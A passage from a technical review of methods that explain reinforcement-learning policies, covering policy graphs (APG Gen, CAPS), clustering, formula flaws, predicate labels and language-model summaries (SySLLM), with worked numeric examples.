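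They also show that a grouping does not determine a single set of probabilities, because any weighting of the states in a group gives a valid average and different weightings can produce different models. Saulières describes the probabilities in APG Gen as averages over the states in a node, but the pseudocode averages over records, so states with more records have more weight. In the four-item problem, the two averages are the same if each state has one record. If the records instead come from one complete run from each of the eight starting states, the probabilities of going from "make item 4" to "make item 3" and "make item 1" change from 0.5 each to 0.25 and 0.75, even though the agent and the world are the same.

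Faccin, Schaub and Delvenne (2020) explain in *State Aggregations in Markov Chains and Block Models of Networks* that a grouped Markov chain satisfies the Markov assumption if and only if the grouping is "lumpable". This means that all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving to any given group, including their own.

The three-group graph fails this test because 0000 always leads to "make item 3" and 0010 never does. The four-group graph passes, and would still pass if item 4 survived one time in four when the agent made item 3, because the chance would be the same with or without item 2 in stock. The problem is therefore differences between states in the same group, not randomness in the world. APG Gen does not check for these differences directly because its scores use only the values.

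Topin and Veloso acknowledge that the assumption causes errors in random worlds, and found that predictions became steadily less accurate further ahead. A user can look for the source of these errors by sorting the records in each node by the node the agent came from. If the next steps differ greatly depending on the previous node, the current node leaves out relevant information about the past. In the three-group graph, all the records that arrive at "make item 4" from "make item 3" continue to "make item 1", compared with half of all the records in "make item 4". The user could then split the node, although there may be no available feature that describes the split.

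The assumption also affects how long the agent appears to stay in a node. Suppose a car always spends exactly 20 steps in a group before leaving. APG Gen counts 19 steps that stay in the group for every one that leaves, so the arrow from the node to itself has a probability of 0.95. The average stay is correct, but the graph implies a 23% chance that the car leaves within five steps. Bewley and Lawry avoid this by counting each visit once, when the agent leaves, and recording the average visit length separately. For a task like Mountain Car, where the agent may repeat an action many times, "stays about 20 steps, then moves to the right-hand slope" is also easier to read than an arrow marked 0.95.

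## Clustering states at several levels of detail

Clustering methods work directly on recorded numbers, such as a car's position and velocity, whereas APG Gen needs yes-or-no features. CAPS clusters the states into a series of groupings, from coarse to fine, then applies a formula to choose one.

### Maps of a game-playing network

CAPS builds on a method for Atari games. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) studied deep Q-networks that played Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. These neural networks estimate action values from the pixels on the screen. For each game, the researchers recorded 120,000 states and the activity of the 512 units in the network's last hidden layer. They then used t-SNE, which draws complex data as a simple map, to place states with similar activity close together. Unlike APG Gen and CAPS, this method uses the network's internal activity.

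The researchers wrote features for each game by hand and coloured the map with them to find out what the clusters meant. For Breakout, these included the ball's position, the number of missing bricks and whether there was a tunnel through the wall. The colours revealed a two-stage strategy in which the agent digs a tunnel on the left, then keeps the ball above the bricks. One cluster came from a bug in the game emulator that let the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel.

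They also automated the grouping with a modified form of K-means, describing each state by its two map coordinates and its estimated value. Ordinary K-means assigns each state to the nearest of K group centres. The modified form also considers the states just before and after it, so consecutive states tend to stay together. The researchers tried 15 to 25 groups because they found smaller graphs too simple and larger ones too cumbersome to analyse.

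McCalmone and colleagues object that this approach needs heavy manual feature engineering. The objection applies to the coloured maps but not to the automatic version, which *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016), a paper from the same group, describes as needing no manual or game-specific work.

Zahavy and colleagues also tested whether their graph could help detect a bad run in progress. They built it from 100 runs and watched 60 new ones, stopping a run once its moves between groups looked more like those of the worst earlier runs than those of the best. The runs they did not stop scored 36% higher than the average of all 60 in Breakout, 20% higher in Seaquest and 4.7% higher in Pacman. They could therefore use the graph to identify some poor runs, but they did not test whether a person taking over would have done better.

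### What CAPS records

The records that CAPS uses, fewer than 500 in all, can come from several runs. Besides the state, the action, the next state and the value, each one holds the policy entropy, which measures how undecided the agent is in one state:

H = −Σ p(a) × ln p(a), summed over the actions a

Here p(a) is the probability that the agent picks action a. With three actions, the entropy is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and about 1.10 if it picks all three equally often. For agents that do not produce probabilities, CAPS instead records the gap between the highest and lowest action values. CAPS later uses these numbers to mark critical nodes.

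The README for McCalmone and colleagues' code gives an example command with three Mountain Car runs. The three runs total fewer than 500 steps only if they average fewer than 167 each. A poor agent takes more steps per run, so its graph may be based on fewer starting points than a good agent's.

### Finding dense regions with a decision tree

CAPS groups the records with CLTree, an algorithm for clustering any kind of data, introduced in *Clustering Through Decision Tree Construction* (Liu, Xia and Yu, 2000). A decision tree normally learns to separate labelled classes, but recorded states have no class labels. CLTree therefore labels every record "real", adds artificial points spread evenly over the same space, and grows a tree that separates the real points from the artificial ones. Regions where real points are unusually dense become clusters.

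According to *FIND IT*, a paper on a related clustering method, CLTree finds the cut that best separates the two kinds of point, then repeats the search on each side. This usually produces too many regions, so CLTree finishes by pruning the tree and merging some of the regions.

As an invented example, a robot works at two benches along a ten-metre corridor. There are 100 records of its position, and CLTree adds 100 artificial points, ten per metre. Cuts at 1, 3, 7 and 8 metres give these regions:

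| Position | Real points | Artificial points | Density of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 m | 0 | 10 | Empty |
| 1–3 m | 55 | 20 | Dense (first bench) |
| 3–7 m | 10 | 40 | Sparse |
| 7–8 m | 35 | 10 | Dense (second bench) |
| 8–10 m | 0 | 20 | Empty |

A policy graph needs the ten records between the benches because they show how the robot gets from one bench to the other, although they might reasonably be treated as outliers in ordinary clustering. McCalmone and colleagues turn the leaves of the tree into abstract states but do not specify what happens to records in sparse regions. An implementation should keep those records, either in their own node or in a neighbouring one.

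Each group has exact boundaries, such as "between 1 and 3 metres", even before CAPS adds a label in words. The choice of units does not affect where the boundaries fall, because CLTree counts points instead of measuring distances. K-means measures distances, so Zahavy and colleagues first had to rescale their three numbers to the same spread.

The main drawback is that density reflects where the agent spends its time, which may have little to do with where its behaviour changes. If the robot always switches on its lights at 2 metres, the density of positions does not reveal this.

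A small sample also limits how many distinctions the tree can make. In Lunar Lander, another of the CAPS test problems, a state consists of eight numbers, and the action and the value bring the total to ten. Cutting each one once would create 1,024 boxes, more than twice the maximum number of records, so the tree cannot separate most combinations.

### Coarser and finer graphs from one tree

A user can stop reading the tree at any level. One level of cuts gives at most two groups, four levels give at most 16, and five give at most 32, though pruning usually leaves fewer. CAPS calls the chosen level the height of the tree and shows example graphs at heights 4 and 5.

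The groupings are nested, so every fine group lies inside exactly one coarse group. This lets a reader zoom in without learning a new graph. For example, a node with 40 records might have an arrow to the goal with a probability of 0.7. One level down, the node might split into a group of 30 records with a probability of 0.9 and a group of 10 with a probability of 0.1. These probabilities average to 0.7 when weighted by number of records, but the finer level shows a large difference between the two groups that the average concealed.

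K-means offers no such guarantee. Runs with 15 and 16 groups can produce quite different boundaries, so comparing the two graphs may not show which group was divided. McCalmon and colleagues say they chose CLTree because it let them control the size of the graph.

APG Gen's graphs are nested too, although Topin and Veloso do not present them that way. APG Gen chooses the feature on which to split a group without using the threshold ε, so lowering ε only splits the existing groups further. A CAPS user picks a level directly, while an APG Gen user has to try a value of ε to see how many nodes it produces.

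### Why the action and the value go into the clustering

Clustering on states alone assumes that an agent does similar things in similar states. Zahavy and colleagues describe an exception in Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine. Surfacing refills the oxygen if the submarine has picked up a diver, but otherwise the player loses a life. Only a few pixels show whether a diver is on board, so two nearly identical screens require opposite actions.

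Zahavy and colleagues also describe an agent that walks to a ball and then returns along an overlapping route. Grouping states by position merges the two journeys, although the agent is going in opposite directions. They separated the journeys by redrawing the return as a mirror image beside the outward one.

CAPS handles such cases by adding the action and the value to the numbers it clusters. On the walk to the ball and back, the action differs between the two directions, and the value usually differs too because the agent is nearer to finishing on the way back. The tree can therefore separate records with the same position.

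This makes separation more likely but doesn't ensure it. The tree can also cut on other numbers, and it may reach its maximum height before it cuts on the action. Some nodes can therefore contain several actions, unlike nodes in APG Gen.

If one of the cuts uses the action, a program must compute the agent's action in a new state before it can place that state in the graph. Using the state's node to predict the same action would then be circular. A fair test has to place the state without using its action, for example by choosing the nearest group on the remaining numbers.

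### The formula for choosing a height

CAPS can choose the height automatically. For each candidate height, let C be the set of groups and |C| the number of groups. CAPS picks the height with the lowest score:

score = value score + mean cluster-policy entropy + α × |C|

The value score checks whether the arrows are consistent with the agent's value estimates:

value score = average over the groups c of (V(c) − V_est(c))²

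V(c) = average value of the recorded states in c

V_est(c) = γ × Σ P(c, c′) × V(c′), summed over all groups c′

Here γ is the discount factor and P(c, c′) is the probability of moving from group c to group c′, counted from the records as in APG Gen.

The cluster policy is the share of each action among the sampled states of one group. Its entropy is calculated with the same formula as policy entropy, using these shares as the probabilities. It is 0 if every record in the group has the same action and about 0.69 if two actions each make up half the records. The last term, α × |C|, adds a fixed penalty for each node.

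McCalmone and colleagues report that the value score and the mean entropy both fell as their graphs grew. The size penalty rises at the same time, so the total is usually lowest at an intermediate graph size.

In this example with invented numbers, a car on a hill receives a reward of −1 per step, with γ = 1 and α = 0.1. The coarser height has one group for the valley and one for the right slope. The finer height splits the valley group by direction of travel. The agent pushes left when moving left and pushes right otherwise.

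| Height | Group | Records | V | Next group | V_est | Squared error | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Valley | 40 | −25 | 95% valley, 5% right slope | −24.25 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Coarse | Right slope | 20 | −10 | 90% right slope, 10% end | −9 | 1 | 0 |
| Fine | Valley, moving left | 20 | −30 | 90% same group, 10% valley moving right | −29 | 1 | 0 |
| Fine | Valley, moving right | 20 | −20 | 90% same group, 10% right slope | −19 | 1 | 0 |
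| Fine | Right slope | 20 | −10 | 90% right slope, 10% end | −9 | 1 | 0 |

For the valley as a whole, V_est is 0.95 × (−25) + 0.05 × (−10) = −24.25. The difference from −25 is 0.75, and its square is 0.56. The end of the task has a value of 0. Averaging over the groups gives:

| | Coarse (2 groups) | Fine (3 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Value score | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Mean cluster-policy entropy | 0.35 | 0 |
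| Size penalty | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Total | 1.33 | 1.30 |

CAPS would choose the finer height by a narrow margin. The coarse graph has a smaller size penalty and a better value score, but it mixes left and right pushes in one node.

### The missing reward

The value scores in this example look odd because the squared error is 1 even though the arrows fit the values exactly. In the fine graph, a car moving left in the valley loses 1 for the next step and is then in a state worth −29 on average, which adds up to its recorded value of −30.

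The cause is that V_est leaves out the reward for the step itself. The value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows, so the estimate should be:

V_est(c) = average reward in c + γ × Σ P(c, c′) × V(c′)

With this correction, the fine graph's value score drops from 1 to 0 and the coarse graph's drops from 0.78 to 0.03. McCalmone and colleagues do not discuss the omission, and Liu and colleagues print the same formula in the later version of the paper. Their software may calculate the score differently.

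The error changes the scores of different graphs by different amounts, so the printed formula can favour a less accurate graph. With a reward of −1 per step, for example, a group whose corrected estimate is 1 too low gets a perfect score of 0, while a group with an exact estimate scores 1.

This happens with the two graphs of the four-item factory problem, the exact one with four nodes and the misleading one with three. Each node contains only one action in either graph, so the entropy is 0. With one record per state, the value scores are:

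| | Three nodes (misleading) | Four nodes (exact) |
|---|---|---|
| Printed formula | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| With the reward added | 0.33 | 0 |

Of these two graphs, CAPS would select the misleading one under the printed formula, whatever the size penalty. With the corrected formula, it would select the exact one as long as α is below 0.33.

Correcting the formula requires a small change to the data, since CAPS does not record rewards. A program could not infer each reward from the values of successive states, because it would then be checking the value estimates against themselves.

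McCalmone and colleagues based the value score on a measure from Zahavy and colleagues that does include the reward. That measure calculates what each group's value should be from the rewards and the arrows, then compares the result with the agent's own estimates. The published equation for this calculation mistakenly has a plus where the standard formula has a minus.

### Adding quantities in different units

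The three parts of the CAPS score also have different units. The value score is in squared units of reward, the entropy is not measured in units of reward, and the size penalty is the number of nodes multiplied by α.

Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged, but it multiplies the values by 10 and the value score by 100. In the invented example, the printed total becomes about 78.7 for the coarse graph and 100.3 for the fine one, so CAPS would now choose the coarse graph even though the car drives exactly the same way.

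Adding the missing reward does not solve this. With α = 0.5, the corrected totals are 1.38 for the coarse graph and 1.50 for the fine one. Multiplying the rewards by 10 raises the coarse graph's total to 4.47 and leaves the fine graph's at 1.50, which reverses the choice again.

The value score can easily outweigh the entropy, so that whether each node shows a clear action has almost no effect on the total. With three actions, the mean entropy can never exceed 1.10, but values in Mountain Car run to dozens of steps, and an average error of 5 adds 25 to the score.

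The right α depends on the scale of the rewards, but McCalmone and colleagues give no value for it in the paper. Their README lists neither α nor the tree settings, so anyone reproducing the graphs must find both in the program files. The paper also does not specify the base of the logarithm in the entropy. Base 2 would make the entropies about 44% larger than the natural logarithm would, enough to change a close decision.

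Zahavy and colleagues avoided these problems by dividing the error in the values by the size of the values, which cancels the units, and by ranking the candidate graphs separately on each of four criteria instead of adding the criteria together. They chose the graph that came near the top of all four lists. Ranking would work for CAPS too, although a tree with only five or six heights gives few candidates to rank.

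Another weakness is that CAPS gives every group equal weight when it averages entropy, however few records the group contains. A single group of 100 records, half with one action and half with another, has an entropy of 0.69. Moving one record of each action into its own group leaves the other 98 as mixed as before, but lowers the mean entropy over the three groups to 0.23. At α = 0.1, the two extra nodes add a penalty of 0.2, which is less than the 0.46 drop in entropy. Weighting each group by its number of records, as Zahavy and colleagues do in their entropy criterion, would remove most of this false gain.

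Until the formula is corrected, the automatically chosen level is best treated as a starting point. The tree already contains the other levels, so the graphs one level above and below are easy to inspect.

### Compared with splitting on importance

The two methods differ in what they can handle and in what a node guarantees:

| | APG Gen | CAPS |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous features | A person supplies the cut-offs | The tree finds cut-offs where the density of records changes |
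| Policies that choose at random | Not supported, because each state needs a single action | Supported, with a probability for each action |
| Size of the graph | Depends indirectly on ε, with at least one node for each action used | Set by the height, which the user or the formula chooses |
| Actions within a node | Always one | One or several |

CAPS therefore suits an agent with continuous inputs and a stochastic policy, where APG Gen would need more preparation or could not be used. APG Gen is the better choice if a supervisor needs to rely on the action printed in a node.

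A CAPS node with several actions is ambiguous. If half its records show "push left" and half show "push right", the agent may be choosing at random in every state, or it may always choose the same action in a given state, with the node combining states where it acts differently. Zahavy and colleagues noticed the same effect in their graphs, where a nearly deterministic agent can appear to choose at random because a group covers more than one situation.

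A user can distinguish these cases by comparing two entropies that CAPS already records. Apart from sampling error, a node's cluster-policy entropy is at least as high as the average policy entropy of its states, and the difference comes from the grouping. If both are 0.69, the agent is choosing at random, but if the cluster-policy entropy is 0.69 and the average policy entropy is 0, the node should be split. McCalmone and colleagues do not suggest this comparison, but it would be useful for their Mountain Car graph. They attribute the mixture of actions at the bottom of the valley to a random policy, although some of it could come from grouping states in which the car moves at different speeds.

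### States that belong to two groups

APG Gen and CAPS both put each state in exactly one group at any level of detail. This is awkward for a state such as a doorway, which belongs to two rooms. Suppose doorway states make up 5% of the records in the group for room 1, half of those records lead into room 2, and no other state in the group leads there directly. The arrow from room 1 to room 2 then has a probability of 2.5%, although a robot standing in the doorway has a 50% chance of entering room 2.

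In *Topology-Aware State Abstraction with Tangle Cores for Markov Decision Processes*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) allow groups to overlap. Their method builds a network from the recorded transitions and looks for places where removing a few states would cut it in two. The well-connected regions on either side become groups, and the states at the cut can belong to both. Each state's membership shares add up to 1, and the predictions for that state are an average of its groups' predictions, weighted by those shares.

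For example, the graph might give a 2% chance of being in room 2 after a step from room 1, and a 98% chance after a step from room 2. A doorway that belongs half to each room then has a predicted 50% chance, which is correct. Shihab and colleagues prove that some division of the doorway between the two rooms gives the correct prediction whenever the doorway's true probability lies between those of the rooms.

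The paper tests the idea on a navigation task with 1,600 states and several goals. With eight groups and each doorway in only one of them, a plan based on the groups earned 89.3% of the best possible reward. Letting doorways belong to several groups raised this to 97.1%, but the paper also reports 99.1% for eight overlapping groups on the same task, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

The method depends on bottlenecks. On a chain of 100 states without any, it produced 94 groups, while a method that compared rewards and transitions needed only eight.

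Shihab and colleagues designed their groups for planning, where a computer can keep track of fractional memberships, but a person reading a policy graph would have to remember that the robot can be in two nodes at once. Giving each important doorway its own node would usually be clearer, though this adds one node per doorway.

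## Putting the groups into words

The groups in CAPS have numerical boundaries, but most readers would find a label such as "at the bottom and moving right slowly" easier to use. Writing such a label requires a set of predicates and a rule for choosing which ones to use for each group. CAPS adapts its rule from an earlier method for robots.

### The shortest exact description

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, developed algorithms that let a robot describe its policy and answer questions from its human co-workers. They applied the algorithms to both hand-written rules and policies from reinforcement learning. Each predicate is a small program that tests a state. For example, "the cart is moving left" might test whether the velocity is below zero.

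Running every predicate on a state gives a row of ones and zeros. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard tool for simplifying logical expressions, then finds the shortest expression that is true of every state in a group and false of all the others. It does this by merging rows that differ in only one place.

The four-item factory problem shows how it works. The agent makes item 4 in states 0000, 0010, 0100 and 0110, where each digit shows whether an item is in stock:

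1. States 0000 and 0010 differ only in item 3, so they merge into "items 1, 2 and 4 are missing".
2. States 0100 and 0110 merge in the same way into "item 2 is in stock, and items 1 and 4 are missing".
3. These two descriptions differ only in item 2, so they merge into "items 1 and 4 are missing".
4. Item 1 is missing in all eight recorded states, so the algorithm can drop it. The final description is "item 4 is missing".

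One odd state can complicate a group's description. Suppose a clustering method also puts 0111 in the group. The shortest exact description becomes "item 4 is missing, or items 2 and 3 are both in stock". This is still correct, but the second half is needed only to include 0111.

According to McCalmone and colleagues, Hayes and Shah's method follows a stricter rule and presents a predicate only if it is true in every state of the group. The odd state would then remove "item 4 is missing" from the label, leaving only "item 1 is missing", which is true of every recorded state. McCalmone and colleagues report that the method often found nothing in common between the states in a group, especially with more data, and suspect that single exceptions were the cause. Exact minimisation can join alternatives with "or", so it fails completely only when a state in the group has the same predicate values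 as a state outside it.

The other problem is that the algorithm's memory use and running time grow exponentially with the number of predicates. A term can require each predicate to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, so each extra predicate triples the number of possible terms. Ten predicates allow 59,049 terms and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. Liu and colleagues give this growth as their reason for dropping the algorithm. A modern computer could still easily handle the ten predicates for Mountain Car, so the growth matters mainly for larger vocabularies.

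### Labels from common predicates

CAPS replaces exact logic with counting. For each group, it builds a label in four steps:

1. Run every predicate on every recorded state in the group.
2. Keep each predicate that is true in more than a share β of those states.
3. If two of the remaining predicates can never be true together, join them with "or". The user supplies the sets of mutually exclusive predicates, which McCalmone and colleagues call "diverse groups".
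4. For any other pair, calculate the Pearson correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the two predicates rise and fall together. Join them with "and" if the correlation is above a threshold, δ, and with "or" if it is not.

McCalmone and colleagues compare the results with Hayes and Shah's method on Cartpole, a task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. They print labels for three groups, shown here in shortened form:

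| Pole (CAPS) | Cart's direction (CAPS) | Cart's position (CAPS) | Hayes and Shah's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing up | Left or right | Left or middle | No label |
| Stabilising to the right or standing up | Right | Middle | Pole not falling left, cart moving right, cart in the middle |
| Stabilising to the left or standing up | Left | Middle | Cart moving left |

The CAPS labels are more informative, but they allow exceptions. If Hayes and Shah's method works as McCalmone and colleagues describe, "cart moving left" is true of every recorded state in the last group. "Middle" may be false for a large minority of them. The comparison covers only three groups, and McCalmone and colleagues do not report how often each method failed to produce a label.

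According to the paper, the threshold guarantees the user at least some relevant description, but this depends on β, and the paper gives no value for it. Suppose the cart is on the left in 40% of a group's states, in the middle in 30% and on the right in 30%. With β = 0.5, the label will not mention position. If exactly one of five position predicates is true in each state, the most common one may be true in only 20% of them, so β must be below 0.2 to guarantee that the label mentions a position. At that level, a label could list four or even all five positions.

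Two mutually exclusive predicates cannot each be true in more than half the states, so step 3 never applies when β is 0.5 or above. A printed label with "left or right" therefore implies that β was below 0.5, assuming the software follows the published rule.

### Choosing between "and" and "or"

For yes-or-no predicates, the correlation depends on three shares. Let p be the share of states where the first predicate is true, q the share where the second is true, and r the share where both are true:

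ρ = (r − pq) / √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Suppose a group has ten states and β = 0.5. "On the left slope" and "moving left slowly" are each true in six states, so both stay in the label. The correlation depends on how many states they share. With δ = 0.5, the results are:

| States where both are true | Correlation | Joining word | States that fit the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.67 | or | 10 |
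| 3 | −0.25 | or | 9 |
| 4 | 0.17 | or | 8 |
| 5 | 0.58 | and | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | and | 6 |

The rule works well at the extremes. If the two predicates are true together in only two states, "and" would mislead the reader about the other eight. If they are true in exactly the same six states, "and" fits because they always occur together, although the whole phrase is still false in the other four states.

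The rule works less well for very common predicates. Suppose two predicates are each true in nine states out of ten, and both are true in eight. The correlation is (0.8 − 0.81) / 0.09, or about −0.11, so CAPS would use "or". Yet "and" would be right in eight of the ten states, compared with five out of ten in the row of the table where the rule chooses "and". This happens because correlation measures whether two predicates vary together, while the reader wants to know whether they are usually true together.

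In the extreme case, a predicate is true in every state, so its standard deviation is 0 and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. For example, if the cart is moving left in all ten states and is in the middle in eight, the correlation is undefined, even though "moving left and in the middle" is clearly the better label.

The published pseudocode has no rule for this case. Numerical software often returns a "not a number" value for such a division, and testing whether that value is greater than δ gives false. A program that followed the pseudocode literally would then print "moving left or in the middle".

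The Cartpole labels suggest that the software does something else. In the last group, Hayes and Shah's method produced "cart moving left", which implies that this predicate was true in every state. Its correlation with every other predicate is therefore undefined, but the CAPS label joins it to the others with "and". The software may treat undefined correlations as a special case, or it may always use "and" between predicates from different sets. According to the README from McCalmone and colleagues, users should add their own predicates in translation.py. A user could add one that is always true and see which word appears next to it.

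A simpler rule would avoid both problems by using "and" whenever two predicates are true together in more than a chosen share of the states. With a threshold of 0.7, the program would choose "and" for the pair that overlaps in eight states and for the predicate that is always true, but not for the pairs in the table.

### Reading a label with several predicates

The pseudocode adds a phrase for each pair of predicates. Three predicates form three pairs, so each predicate appears twice in the label. Five predicates form ten pairs, so the label would contain twenty mentions of predicates.

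Even without the repetition, a chain of "and" and "or" can be ambiguous. For example, "the pole is standing up and the cart is moving left or in the middle" could mean that the pole is always standing up and the cart is either moving left or in the middle. It could also mean that either the pole is standing up and the cart is moving left, or the cart is in the middle. A falling pole on a cart in the middle fits only the second meaning.

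The printed labels avoid this ambiguity by using "either … or" within a set of exclusive predicates and "and" between sets. This format is better than the pseudocode's, but Liu and colleagues print the same pseudocode and labels in the later version of the paper.

The better format can still hide which predicates occur together. The first Cartpole label allows four combinations of direction and position, although McCalmone and colleagues write that their labels present combinations that occurred in the data. Suppose the cart always moves right when it is on the left, and always moves left when it is in the middle. Only two of the four combinations would occur, and the label would not show that direction depends on position.

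A label may fit none of the states in its group. For example, three predicates from different sets could each be true in six of ten states, with two of them true in each of nine states and none true in the tenth. Joining the three with "and" would produce a label that is false in every state. With β = 0.9, however, all three must be true together in more than 70% of the states.

The labels therefore describe typical members of a group, while the boundaries in the clustering tree determine which states belong to it. If the three Cartpole labels come from the same graph, a state in which the pole is standing up and the cart is moving right in the middle fits both the first and the second, so a reader can't tell from the labels which node it belongs to. APG Gen's descriptions, by contrast, do determine membership for recorded states.

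A predicate can be common in a group without distinguishing it from other groups. All three Cartpole labels include "in the middle", so those words do little to separate the groups. A program could compare how often each predicate holds in the group with how often it holds in all the records, and list the predicates with the largest differences first.

Showing the percentage of a group's states that meet each condition would solve several of these problems. A node might read "moving left 100%, in the middle 80%, pole standing up 60%". This needs no joining words, shows how common the exceptions are and takes up little more space than a sentence. The reader still wouldn't know how often the conditions occur together, so the program could add the most common full combination of conditions and its percentage.

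### A summary written by a language model

SySLLM (Synthesized Summary using Large Language Models) has a language model describe the whole policy in prose, without grouping states. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) first turn the agent's runs into text. One captioner describes what the agent can see at each step, such as a locked door ahead and a key to the left, and another names the action. In their tests, both captioners followed hand-written rules.

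The language model, OpenAI's older GPT-4 Turbo, received these captions, the rewards, a description of the task and instructions for the summary. The instructions covered recurring patterns, how the agent handled obstacles, differences between runs and how far the agent could see. For most agents, the log covered 50 runs. If a log is too long for the model to read at once, SySLLM splits it up, summarises each part and then summarises those summaries.

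Language models can give a different answer each time, so SySLLM generates several candidate summaries and selects one. In the earlier version of *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used ten. The program converts each candidate into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists and picks the candidate that is fifth closest to the average. Admoni and colleagues found that the closest summaries tended to be general and the most distant ones too specific to particular situations. This step selects for a balance of detail, not for accuracy, so an error that most of the candidates share is likely to be in the chosen one too.

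Seven of the nine agents tested worked in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles, and two in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. In one MiniGrid task, an agent had to find a key and unlock a door. The summary for a version of this agent that could see only a three-by-three area described it as following the wall on its right and reacting only to nearby objects. The summary for an agent that chose actions at random described unstructured behaviour, such as picking up keys and dropping them unused.

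### Checking for invented statements

A language model can write a plausible sentence about something the agent never did. To measure this, Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students who had trained reinforcement learning agents. For each of eight agents, three of the students watched a two-minute video and wrote a summary, following much the same instructions as the model. The researchers then split all the summaries into separate points and compared them, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match.

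Recall is the share of an expert's points that the model's summary covered. Precision is the share of the model's points that the experts supported. An expert might agree with a point they hadn't thought to write down, so the researchers showed each expert the model's additional points and asked whether they matched the agent's behaviour.

Average recall was 0.840 and average precision was 0.839. Several averages for individual agents were below 0.8, although Admoni and colleagues describe the scores as consistently above that level. Recall was 0.687 for the agent with the wider view in the key-and-door task, and precision was 0.769 for an agent that avoided moving obstacles.

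The precision of 0.839 is only a rough measure of how many of the model's statements were true. Partial matches account for some of the missing 16%, and the experts saw only two minutes of video, so they may have rejected points that were true of other runs. They may also have accepted false points that sounded reasonable. All three experts rejected the statement that one agent "frequently checks for walls in its path". This describes a mental process, which a record of states and actions cannot confirm.

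Comparing a summary with the known facts can reveal errors that expert agreement would not. The full example that Admoni and colleagues print in the 2025 version refers to 70 episodes, although they logged 50. The prompt gives 70 as the maximum number of steps in an episode, which may be the source of the error. In the same summary, the model infers that the agent has a limited range of vision and must move closer to detect distant objects. According to the paper, however, this agent can see every grid cell in the 180-degree field in front of it. The prompt may have contributed to this mistake by stating that the agent might see only part of the grid.

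A program could catch a misstated number of episodes by counting them. It could also test a statement such as "the agent opens the red door before the blue one" by counting the runs in which this happened. Statements about what the agent knows or intends would need a different kind of evidence, and leaving them out would be safer.

### What readers made of the prose

Admoni and colleagues also compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a method that selects short video clips of important and varied moments from an agent's runs. They recruited 200 people online and kept the responses of 192. Each participant watched a two-minute video of an agent and then rated both kinds of summary. The text received higher ratings on all eight scales, including clarity, completeness and accuracy, and 75.5% of participants preferred it.

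In another task, each participant saw only one kind of summary. They had to match a summary to one of three agents shown in 20-second videos, and did this three times. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents (p-values of 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). For the agent with the three-by-three view, the people who read the text were significantly more confident in their answers.

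The study therefore gives stronger evidence that people like the text than that they learn more from it. Higher confidence without a clear gain in accuracy would be a problem for a supervisor deciding whether to trust an agent. Some participants also drew conclusions that the text could not support. One wrote that it had helped them identify "many strategies and code that the agent is using", although the language model's only input was captions of the agent's behaviour.

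### Prose compared with a labelled graph

No study described here compares SySLLM with a policy graph, but their methods suggest what each is good for. One sentence of prose can describe a pattern that extends over many steps. For example, SySLLM described an agent in a room with two doors as opening the red door before the blue one. A reader of a graph would have to follow a path through several nodes to learn this. Prose can also mention occasional lapses, such as unnecessary turns when many obstacles are nearby.

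SySLLM needs no hand-written predicates, but someone still has to build the captioner, which means choosing the vocabulary at an earlier stage. If the captions leave out an object's colour, the language model cannot report that the agent reacts to it, whereas a missing predicate in CAPS affects only the label.

Prose mainly loses the graph's definite prediction for each state, which a program can check against the agent's actions. A description such as "turns towards the nearest key or door" is harder to test, because someone must first decide what counts as nearest and what the agent should do if two keys are equally close. The wording can also change when the model runs again, whereas a fixed set of predicates and thresholds gives the same label for the same records.

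The two approaches could work together. A program could count the predicates in each node and the transitions between nodes, and a language model could turn those numbers into a paragraph. Each sentence would refer to particular nodes and transitions, so a reader could check it against the numbers.

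## Reading the graph: critical states and what-if questions

In the Mountain Car graph published by McCalmone and colleagues, CAPS outlines in red the critical nodes, where the choice of action is especially important. In the 2023 version, each node also shows how many steps the agent still needs and how likely it is to fail.

### From the valley to the flag

Liu and colleagues suggest starting at the node "At the bottom and Moving right slowly" and following the likeliest actions from there. The trip has three stages:

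1. At the bottom, the agent alternates between pushing left, pushing right and coasting, and the car gains speed as it swings back and forth.
2. The car reaches "High up on the left slope and Moving left slowly", a critical node. The agent coasts there 100% of the time.
3. The car runs down through the valley, rises quickly up the right slope and reaches the flag.

The first label does not quite fit the start of a run. In the version documented by the Farama Foundation, the car starts at rest between positions −0.6 and −0.4. The equations imply that, without a push, it would roll left from most of these positions. Like other CAPS labels, this one describes typical states in the node.

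McCalmone and colleagues write that, once the agent stops accelerating high on the left slope, the car's momentum is enough to carry it to the goal. The Farama Foundation's equations contradict this. The track's height rises and falls with sin(3x), where x is the car's position, and sin(3x) is 0.44 at the left end of the track and 1.00 at the flag. A car moving left has to stop before it can come back, so it starts its return from a point where sin(3x) is at most 0.44. If it only coasted, it would get no further than about position 0.15, short of the flag at 0.5. The agent must therefore push right on the way back, and a reader should look for that push on the arrows after the critical node.

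Following only the most likely arrows can also make the agent seem more predictable than it is. If four arrows in a row each have a probability of 0.6, that exact path has a probability of only 13% in the graph.

### How CAPS marks a critical node

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues introduced the idea of critical states in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018). They argue that in most states the outcome is similar whatever the agent does, so a person can learn the essentials of a policy from the few states where the action matters. For example, on an empty motorway, it makes little difference whether a self-driving car speeds up or slows down slightly. But if a vehicle in front brakes hard, the car has to brake immediately.

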